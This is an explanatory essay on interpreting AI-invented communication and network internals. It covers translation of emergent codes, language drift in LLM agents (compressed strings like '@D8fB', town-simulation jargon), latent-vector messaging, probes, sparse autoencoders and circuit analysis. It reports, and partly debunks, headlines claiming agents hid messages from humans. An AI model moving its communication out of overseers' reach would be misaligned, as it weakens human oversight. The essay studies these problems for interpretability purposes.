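A mistranslation can seem plausible by itself but conflict with later text. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a translator that turns "reef" into "ocean basin". The first paragraph still reads well, but the next one mentions many sea turtles, which do not live that deep. GPT-3 assigned the two paragraphs together a probability about 10,000 times lower than the version with the reef. The translator could change "sea turtles" too, but keeping its translations consistent would get harder as the number of texts grew.

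Goldwasser and colleagues calculated how much text is needed to translate a language from its patterns alone, using two simplified models of language. In the first, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Their example has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones, "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* and "eat" occur in every sentence of their language, so they probably match. *Siarc* and "sharks" should also match, because they are the only words that occur twice in one sentence. *Eog* is the other word that occurs with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", and *bennog* should be "herring", and these translations are all roughly correct.

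Suppose there are n things with English names, r of them have names in the other language, and each is related to d others on average. The two languages agree on the facts to a degree α, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. After m sentences, the share of mistranslated sentences is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most:

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The second term shrinks as the learner collects more sentences, but the first doesn't, because it represents words whose relations are too similar for the learner to tell apart with any amount of text. Words with more relations are easily confused with fewer others, so the first term falls as d rises. If the agreement α is halved, each word needs four times as many relations to keep this term the same.

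The second model makes no assumption about grammar. It supposes that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose that a wrong translator mistranslates a share ε of texts, and that each mistranslation has a chance α of being nonsense. The chance that m texts expose no nonsense is about e^(−αεm). With N translators to choose from, a bad one could easily survive by luck unless N × e^(−αεm) is small. The error of the survivors should therefore be no more than about:

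ln N / (α × min(m, T))

T is the number of different texts in the language. It appears in the bound because a learner who has already seen every text gains nothing from more recordings. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the bound up to a constant, and also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

A richer language may be easier to translate because its extra texts give more chances to catch a mistake, as long as the translator doesn't become more complicated too. Suppose each possible translator takes 1,000 bits to describe, so that ln N is about 693, and α is 0.1. Leaving out the constants, the error could be about 10 per cent for a language with 70,000 texts and about 1 per cent for one with 700,000. Goldwasser and colleagues think the translator need not become more complicated, because it only has to know which words to use, not facts such as that calves nurse from their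 mothers. They mention a leading translation model with 5 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3.

This condition fails for a code that gives each object an arbitrary serial number. Such a code can have T! different dictionaries, and ln T! grows faster than T, so the guarantee becomes useless however rich the code is. The benefit of richness for invented signals therefore depends on regular structure, which the reward does not ensure.

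A prior is also harder to supply for agents' signals than for whales'. People know that whales have mothers and avoid predators, but they may not know what an agent would signal about. If the prior gives no probability to "colour and shape match", the learner can't correctly interpret the parity code's second character. Goldwasser and colleagues say their models are not meant to describe real languages, and their bounds ignore the computing time needed to search through the translators. Their experiments used synthetic languages, and the relational ones had at most ten words.

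Fluent results also wouldn't prove that the translator was right. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a partial check for sufficiently complex languages. The test translates a conversation one piece at a time and checks whether the English makes more sense in the original order than in a shuffled one. If the translator invents each piece without regard to the input, the order should make no difference. The test needs messages that follow from one another, which the separate rounds of a referential game don't provide.

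### An invented code turned into captions

Levy, Paradise and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to translate an emergent language without parallel data (*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, 2025). Their agents played a game using about 117,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection with five English captions per photograph. The sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, followed by an end marker. The receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten.

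The researchers ran four versions of the game, each with a different rule for choosing the nine other photographs. In the Random game, they could be any photographs. In the Category game, they showed the same kind of object as the target, so the agents might have to tell one giraffe from another. In the Supercategory game, they showed objects from the same broad class as the target, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe. In the Inter-category game, the nine photographs came from nine different categories, all different from the target's, though photographs from different categories might still share a person or some other object.

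Levy and colleagues collected the messages from each game and trained a translation system on them. They started with a model pre-trained on English, continued its training on the messages and MSCOCO captions, and then applied denoising and back-translation. They never showed the system which caption went with which message. They scored each translation against all five captions of the photograph the sender had seen and kept the highest score. They also used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well each translation fitted its photograph.

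| Messages from | Receiver correct, % | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category game | 70.5 | 6.78 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4 | 9.27 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random game | 80.2 | 7.79 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4 | 7.71 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6 | 14.34 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

The best BLEU score, 9.21, is low for ordinary translation. It is higher than the 5.65 that the same system scored on Chinese captions of MSCOCO photographs, but the system had only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from and was poor at Chinese. It translated a caption about two zebras as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field", much as the German system confused four with eight. Real MSCOCO captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between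 the untrained agents' score and that of real captions.

Some translations were close. For a photograph captioned "A counter topped with a sandwich on a plate", the system produced "A white plate topped with a sandwich on a table". It described a woman on a tennis court as a man. Another translation ended with "and a mouse", though the picture had none. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. They chose the examples in their appendix from the 1,000 translations with the best BLEU scores, so these show the system at its best.

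The agents used only a small part of their code. Six symbols from a vocabulary of 64 allow about 69 billion messages, yet fewer than 7 per cent of the test messages in any game were absent from training. If the entropies are in bits, the Inter-category game's 7.71 is equivalent to about 210 equally common messages. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory gives little reason to expect translation to succeed with such a small language. The game with the highest entropy also had the lowest BLEU score, whereas one might expect it to have the highest if richer languages were easier to translate. This does not refute the theory, because the games also differed in other ways and the theory describes the best possible translator.

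### Translation or guesswork?

A system that ignored the messages and wrote typical captions would still get some credit, because many captions contain phrases like "a man riding a" and each output is compared with five captions. Levy and colleagues' main control does not rule this out. When they trained the same system on messages from untrained agents, it scored 0.07, but a score this low suggests that the system was not producing normal captions. By the researchers' measure, none of the word sequences in its output had occurred in the training text. The control shows that the trained agents' messages had enough structure for the system to learn to write captions from them, but not how closely those captions followed the messages.

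A better control would shuffle the finished translations among the photographs and score them again, or give every photograph the same typical caption. The difference between that score and 9.21 would be due to the messages. Levy and colleagues report no such control. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has one for a different kind of translator. It replaces the evidence given to a judge with evidence from another conversation, and counts only the gain over that result as information from the original evidence.

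There is some evidence that the messages had a general subject. In a separate test with photographs of a single kind of object, Levy and colleagues predicted each photograph's broad class from its message by choosing the class that most often went with that message. Across twelve classes, the predictions had an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 0.64 out of 1. For 67 per cent of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one class. So the system probably did pick up some subjects, such as food or sport, but it is more doubtful that it picked up finer details. In one example from the Category game, the sender repeated a single symbol, and the system wrote "A man riding a skateboard down a street". A single repeated symbol can hardly have had separate parts for the man, the skateboard and the street. At most the message stood for a type of scene, and the system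 added the rest from what it had learned about captions.

Levy and colleagues also checked whether the same photographs were easy to translate in different runs of the Inter-category game. The correlation between runs was near zero, which they take as a sign that each pair of agents had invented its own code and conveyed different things. That fits other findings about such codes. But the scores would also vary at random between runs if they depended largely on whether a guess happened to match a caption, so a shuffled control would help here too.

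The system had no paired examples, but it did have several other clues. One was that the English text described the same collection of photographs that the agents had played with. Marchisio and colleagues' results with mismatched texts show how much this shared subject matter can help.

The agents' vision was another possible link between their signals and human categories. Both agents used the same network, pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Before the agents sent any messages, the network was already good at separating the kinds of things that people name. The experiments with noise showed that this training doesn't force agents to signal those categories, but it makes such signals easier to invent.

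The rules of the Inter-category game gave the agents a further reason to signal the target's category. Human annotators had assigned the categories, and none of the other photographs came from the target's category, so signalling it would often be enough for the receiver to identify the target. Levy and colleagues describe this as partial supervision, and it may explain why this game had the best translations. In the Category game, naming the category would not have helped, and the researchers suspect that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size.

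The researchers also tried many vocabulary sizes and message lengths before translating, and kept the ones that gave the best results. They acknowledge that the shared vision network may limit how far their findings apply, and suggest repeating the work with separate networks or networks trained from scratch. Agents trained that way might invent a code that has much less in common with English captions, and the only link left between the two would be that both describe the same photographs.

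## What if the agents started from English?

Levy and colleagues' agents began with symbols that meant nothing. Agents built on large language models begin with English or another human language, which the models learned from human text, so people can read their first messages. If the language then changes gradually, an interpreter with a complete log can trace each change from those messages and use them as a partial guide to what later ones mean.

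Researchers call this kind of change language drift. It happens when agents start with a human language but are judged on something other than ordinary usage, such as winning a game or keeping messages short. One example is when Lazaridou and colleagues' sender used "dolphin" for a picture of open sea.

In a better-known case, Facebook AI Research published work in June 2017 on agents that negotiated over a set of items. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the training rewarded good deals but not grammatical English. When two agents trained against each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well but read like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages humanlike. The press reported that frightened engineers had shut down an AI that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, a visiting researcher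 at the lab, spent considerable effort correcting this story.

It's unclear whether the strings meant anything. A word repeated three times might have stood for three items, or it might have had no effect on the other agent. We can't tell which from the score, but swapping messages, as Lowe and colleagues did, might have shown it.

Researchers can limit drift by mixing ordinary language into the training, but this preserves the words better than their meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their sender on its 100 labels throughout, but the meaning of "dolphin" still drifted.

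### A code for treating an alien

Agents built on current language models can drift from English without further training, because they can build on earlier messages. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies this using a platform that gives agents a task and records their messages. One task is a spot-the-differences game. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, describes another, in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. A stranger at the scene can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and the doctor who does can only talk to the stranger remotely. The patient gets worse if they take too long to communicate.

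*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that began in plain English and developed new vocabulary and grammar over repeated rounds. After several rounds, one instruction had shrunk from a full English sentence to five characters, "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them.

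Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that codes like this arose only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions, and ran on the strongest current models. Once a code existed, however, weaker models could learn it, and new agents could learn it just by observing it in use.

The researchers describe the codes as compositional and morphologically productive, meaning the agents could combine smaller parts into new expressions, much as English speakers can add "-ed" to a new verb. They also call the codes incomprehensible to humans. But if a weaker model can learn a code from usage alone, the record of that usage must contain enough information to learn it. A person with the same record might learn it too, given enough time.

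An agent that has learned one of these codes also knows English, so an interpreter could ask it for a translation. Andreas and colleagues had no such bilingual speakers to consult about neuralese. The agent's translation would be useful evidence, but the agent might use the code correctly and still explain it badly, as people often do with the grammar of their own language. The interpreter would have to compare the explanation with what the agents do.

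### New language or encoded English?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call these codes languages and report that they depart from the English the models learned. The codes could still be a cipher for English, in which case an interpreter could in principle recover the original of each message. But if the agents have developed more than a cipher, some messages may never have had an English version.

Simple abbreviation can't explain "@D8fB". A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so there are 95⁵, or about 7.7 billion, five-character strings, and choosing one conveys about 33 bits. English prose carries roughly one bit per character, so an arbitrary 100-character sentence would need about 100 bits. Five characters can be enough only because both agents already know what kinds of instruction to expect, so a codebreaker who had the string but not the earlier rounds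 would be missing most of the message.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) supports the view that such codes stay close to human language. It describes compact notations that language models develop when a method selects for correct answers per token. The successful notations drop narrative text and keep symbols for things like variables, subgoals and checks. The models had already learned mathematical notation and abbreviations from people, and the paper concludes that this limits what they invent. It adds that a symbol survives because it reliably helps the models reason, whether or not people can understand it.

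Agents that start from English can develop a code that expresses things they never said in English. Suppose they shorten "blue" to "b" and "three seconds" to "3", and later combine these parts into an instruction that neither agent ever wrote out in full. An interpreter could still read it by tracing each part back to English, provided that the agents combine the parts in the same way each time.

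### Following a code back

Suppose the doctor first writes "Press the blue side for three seconds". Two rounds later this has become "press blue 3s", then "blue3", and finally "b3". An interpreter can compare each version with the previous one and check whether the stranger still does the same thing. If so, probably only the wording has changed, but if the stranger presses a different side, the meaning may have changed too.

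The method becomes less reliable as the number of changes grows. If an interpreter has a 95 per cent chance of reading each change correctly, and mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, the chance of reading all of 20 changes correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Checking the stranger's actions along the way should catch many mistakes.

Gaps in the log are harder. If the middle rounds are missing, "b3" could mean "blue, three seconds" or "bottom, three times". The stranger's actions would usually show which is right, but not if the blue side was always at the bottom and three presses took three seconds. "Red" and "circle" are just as hard to tell apart when every red object is a circle. The missing rounds might have shown which meaning of "b3" was right.

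Agents can also agree on a code instead of gradually shortening a phrase. If they decide during a postmortem to label eight treatments A to H, D will not come from any earlier word, and a reader who sees only the later instructions might think it stands for "dose" or "dark". The postmortem would be the nearest thing to a Rosetta Stone, because it would give the meaning in English. It could even define a property that no human word covers. If an agent had written "add m when colour and shape fit the usual pairing", it would have explained the parity character, whose meaning a translator restricted to a list of ordinary words could not find.

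GlossoGen records everything that happens, so its researchers can go back to the discussions in which the agents settled on a convention. In other cases, an interpreter may have only the messages sent during the task, without those discussions.

Some invented words don't come from English. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents spent 200 rounds naming five unfamiliar objects and settled on one shared invented word for each. A log can show when each word appeared and how it spread, but there is no English phrase to trace it back to. The researchers instead linked each word to its object and to the English descriptions closest to it according to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. As with other fixed lists, one description will always be closest, even if it fits poorly.

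An interpreter also needs to know which agents talked to each other. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli has studied how shared names spread using the Naming Game, in which agents meet in pairs, propose names for something and learn from the result. No agent can see the whole group, yet one name can eventually replace all the others. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an earlier version with people, who earned a reward when they and their partner gave the same name to a face. In groups where everyone mixed freely, one name took over. Where contacts were more restricted, different local names could survive. A glossary drawn from one part of a population of agents may therefore be wrong for another.

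### Familiar words in the simulated towns

Readers can miss a change in the meaning of a familiar word, whereas a string like "@D8fB" is obviously unreadable. The New York company Emergence reported many such changes in September 2026, after running agents for 16 days in simulated towns. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergence World* that the company built the platform because most tests of agents give a score after minutes or hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks.

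Emergence set up eight worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. The agents had jobs, memories, a currency and a reputation system, and nobody asked them to invent expressions. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, and SmarterArticles give the meanings and counts of several that caught on:

| Expression | Reported meaning | Uses |
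|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | past actions are on record and will count later | about 5,000 |
| cold read (mixed world) | a check by someone with no stake in the outcome | 1,472 |
| name-first (Claude world) | putting one's own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it | 1,065 |
| clean null (GPT world) | a verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

These are all ordinary English words, but a reader could easily guess their meanings wrong. Actors use "cold read" to mean reading a script aloud without rehearsal, and fortune-tellers use it to mean guessing facts about a stranger.

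SmarterArticles uses "cold read" to explain a Claude agent's praise for "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". If a cold read is a disinterested check, the paper had survived three independent reviews. This is a good example of tracing a phrase through earlier usage. Baronchelli also reports that agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands".

The method works less well on a DeepSeek agent's sentence, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles concludes that the parts are recoverable, since demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset and "ghosted" is common internet slang. But knowing these words does not explain what the valve was, and according to Fernández de Lis, the researchers could not decipher the sentence.

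The researchers also measured the share of messages they could not understand. Within days, it approached 55 per cent in the Gemini world and 50 per cent in the GPT world, and passed 40 per cent in the Claude world. It reached 20 per cent for DeepSeek, but stayed under 5 per cent for Qwen and Mistral almost throughout. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

These figures count messages that readers knew they couldn't follow. They would miss a message that a reader misunderstood without realizing it, so a low figure doesn't mean the agents kept to ordinary usage. SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers", the most frequent expression in the table, to an agent running on Mistral, whose world was among the easiest to read.

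Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that agents used less jargon when different models took part. This may be because agents built on the same model can guess each other's shortcuts more easily. But Emergence ran each world only once, so the difference might not appear again. People who work together develop jargon too, so it would also help to know how much of a busy specialist team's correspondence an outsider can follow.

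### What the headlines added

The headline on Fernández de Lis's article gives the agents a motive by saying they invented a language "to shut humans out". Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) calls the language secret, though its summary mentions only shorthand and new word meanings. Baronchelli finds the results exciting but says the experiment has not shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations.

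Baronchelli distinguishes between messages that had become compressed, messages that relied on shared metaphors, and messages whose technical jargon did not clearly refer to anything. The headlines treat these as the same thing. An interpreter may be able to expand a compressed message or trace a metaphor. But jargon that refers to nothing has no correct translation, so any translation an interpreter gives it will be made up.

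Other researchers could not yet check the proposed meanings when SmarterArticles published its account later that month. Emergence had released the agents' profiles, the rules of the worlds and interactive replays, but not the full transcripts, so nobody outside the company could look up the first uses of "cold read" or find uses that didn't fit the reported meaning.

### Agents that exchange vectors

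Text logs help an interpreter only if the agents send text. The agents in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* send each other their internal states instead, so the interpreter has no first message in English to start from.

If training adjusts both agents together, the same information can take many numerical forms. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, c for colour and s for shape. The sender could replace them with u = c + s and v = c − s, and the receiver could recover the originals as c = (u + v)/2 and s = (u − v)/2. For a longer vector h, the sender could multiply by any matrix A that has an inverse, and the receiver could multiply by A⁻¹ to undo the change. The receiver would act the same way in each case, so the reward doesn't favour any of these forms.

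Agents that send the states their models computed while processing text have less freedom to invent signals, because training on human language shaped those states. An experimenter can also record which text the sender processed before it produced a vector. The vector may contain only part of that text, or something the model inferred from it, so the text is not necessarily a translation.

Saved copies of the agents from earlier in training would let an interpreter trace how the code developed, but the earlier messages would normally be vectors too. The interpreter could trace the code back to English only if the agents had started by sending text and switched to vectors gradually, so that for a while both were available.

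## Why do a network's internal states pose the same problem?

Each layer of a neural network acts as a sender to the next, and its activations are the messages. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers each layer multiplies its input by, but scores only the final output. The activations can therefore take any form that leads to the right output.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer describes the four coloured shapes with two numbers. The first, c, is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and the second, s, is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. We can rotate all four vectors by the same angle, about 53 degrees, by replacing c and s with:

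u = 0.6c − 0.8s

v = 0.8c + 0.6s

| Object | Original (c, s) | Rotated (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| red square | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| blue circle | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| blue square | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

Neither new number gives the colour or the shape by itself. But the next layer can undo the rotation, just as an agent can undo a change to the vectors it receives, because c = 0.6u + 0.8v and s = −0.8u + 0.6v. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and R is the rotation, then for every input x:

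W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

The network on the right has different weights and activations from the one on the left, but gives the same output for every input. There is one such network for every angle, so the first coordinate has no single meaning that holds for all of them. As in Putnam's permutation argument, a change in one place cancels a change in another.

The rotation preserves some relationships between states. Going from a red object to a blue one of the same shape adds (0.6, 0.8), whether the shape is a circle or a square. Researchers therefore usually look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful coordinates.

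Most real networks also apply a non-linear function to each number separately, which removes some of this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would turn the rotated red square into (0, 0.6), and the next layer could no longer recover the original. Two freedoms remain, as Paulo and Belrose note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). An engineer can reorder the numbers, called neurons, if their weights move with them, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. With ReLU, the engineer can also multiply a neuron's input by any positive number and divide its output by the same number.

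Language models keep more freedom than this between layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream, a shared vector that each component reads from and adds its output to. Components do this through weight matrices, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to compensate. Many models also divide the vector by its overall size before each step, but rotation doesn't change that size. If the model then rescales each coordinate, the engineer can merge that rescaling into the next matrix before rotating the stream.

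In any one trained model the coordinates have definite values, and training may favour some coordinates over others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, mention indirect evidence for this, such as single neurons with unusually large activations. But if two copies of a model start training from different random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 17 to have the same function in both.

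### Known tokens at both ends

People can read a language model's input and output tokens, so both ends of the network provide anchors. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the output end. To produce its next token, a model multiplies its last activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

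This works only if the earlier layer uses roughly the same directions as the last one. The shared stream makes that plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Later versions try to correct for any difference. The tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer, and the J-lens estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer on average.

All of these produce single tokens, but many concepts need several. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Their method uses such tokens to propose whole phrases, then compares each phrase's vector with the activation. Averaged over five models, on 2,400 questions of this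 kind, it put the right concept in the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5 per cent when it started from a newer lens.

Most of the failures occurred because the method had not proposed the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and lens. Like Andreas and colleagues' translator, the method can't find a meaning missing from its list.

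### Probes

A researcher who has labels for some property can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from an activation. If a probe can identify nouns and verbs in sentences it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about parts of speech. The labels are the anchors, so the researcher can find only properties that somebody has labelled.

A probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Suppose an activation consists of the parity code's two characters, one for colour and one for whether the object fits the pairing. A linear probe, which adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, can get the shape right for at most three of the four objects. A probe with a hidden layer can get all four right by working out whether the two characters match. The activation contained the information about shape, but the second probe had to compute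 the shape from it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using the 45 part-of-speech tags from a standard collection of labelled text. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

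| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be slightly more accurate only because it makes words easier to tell apart.

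One criticism of control tasks is that a high score may partly reflect the activations, since each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that randomness rules this out. Its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a complicated probe counts against the result.

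Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts possible in each experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's internal states lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

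Even a selective probe may find information that later layers don't use, just as an observer could have decoded messages that the agents in Lowe and colleagues' payoff games ignored. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Directions labelled from examples

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for meaningful directions without a list of properties. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

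h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h accurately and, in the standard version, to keep the sum of the z values small. As a result, most z values are zero for any given activation, and researchers hope that the few directions with nonzero values stand for separate concepts.

The penalty doesn't always favour the concepts a person would choose. For the four rotated vectors, a natural dictionary has one direction for "blue" and one for "square". The blue square then uses both directions with a value of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. If the dictionary has room for a third direction, pointing at the blue square, the autoencoder can use that one alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty is lower, but the dictionary now represents "blue square" as a concept unrelated to "blue".

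Each direction, or feature, then needs a label. Researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, find the passages that activate the feature most, and ask a language model what they have in common. They can test the label by measuring how well it predicts where the feature is active. A label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when labels were tested only on random passages, though the features still scored better than the alternatives tested.

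A label can also miss exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes features for "starts with S" that fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" covers that case instead. Someone who looked only at passages where the general feature was active would miss the exception. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that labels based on example passages describe what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents, and cites evidence that these labels can miss the feature's effect on the output.

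The features also depend on which activations the dictionary is trained on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an exchange in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. An ordinary autoencoder, which processes one token at a time, mostly found features for digits and arithmetic. One trained on activations averaged over a whole reply found a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Both descriptions fit the exchange, but only the second would alert a reader to the mistake.

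Paulo and Belrose tested whether the dictionary depends on chance. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two features' directions were similar enough. In a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent.

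Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had no equivalent. Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in each occurred in none of the others. One dictionary could therefore contain thousands of accurate entries and still lack many equally good ones.

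The figures depend on the type of autoencoder. In earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design, more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. Barez and colleagues add that common, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary most.

With real activations, nobody has a list of true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together about 20 at a time, using some much more often than others. The autoencoders reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones,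 and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test that used features to edit the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. Good scores on the usual tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

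### Readable features in untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) went further and randomized the language model itself. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using both trained models and versions with random weights. In many settings, labels for the random models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores dropped to near chance.

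One explanation, suggested by this last result, is that a random network still turns the word "river" into much the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "river" and the label will be correct. But the label describes the input text, and the network has only converted the word to another form.

Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned unless we compare them with labels from an untrained copy.

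*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar check in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The 2025 paper recommends comparing every finding with the result from a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights.

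### How many explanations fit one network?

Instead of labelling single directions, researchers can try to explain how a network carries out a whole task. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and then try to say what each part does. But a network may contain more than one circuit that reproduces the same behaviour.

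Suppose a network has to report whether an object breaks the parity code's pairing of red with circle and blue with square. With c and s as before, it could use either of these pairs of neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(c + s) and h₂ = ReLU(c + s − 1), combined as h₁ − 2h₂
- g₁ = ReLU(c − s) and g₂ = ReLU(s − c), combined as g₁ + g₂

Suppose a network has two pairs of neurons, and each pair gives 0 if an object is both blue and square or neither, and 1 if it is only one of them. The first pair counts how many of "blue" and "square" apply and resets the count to 0 if both do. The second looks for a blue object that is not square or a square that is not blue. If the network averages the two results and reports a mismatch whenever the average is above ¼, either pair is enough by itself, because deleting the other only lowers the average for a mismatch from 1 to ½. Two researchers could each find a different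 pair, confirm that it works alone, and publish different algorithms for the same network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with networks trained on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. In one approach, they found circuits and then interpreted them. In the other, they started from an algorithm and searched for the parts of the network that could be carrying it out.

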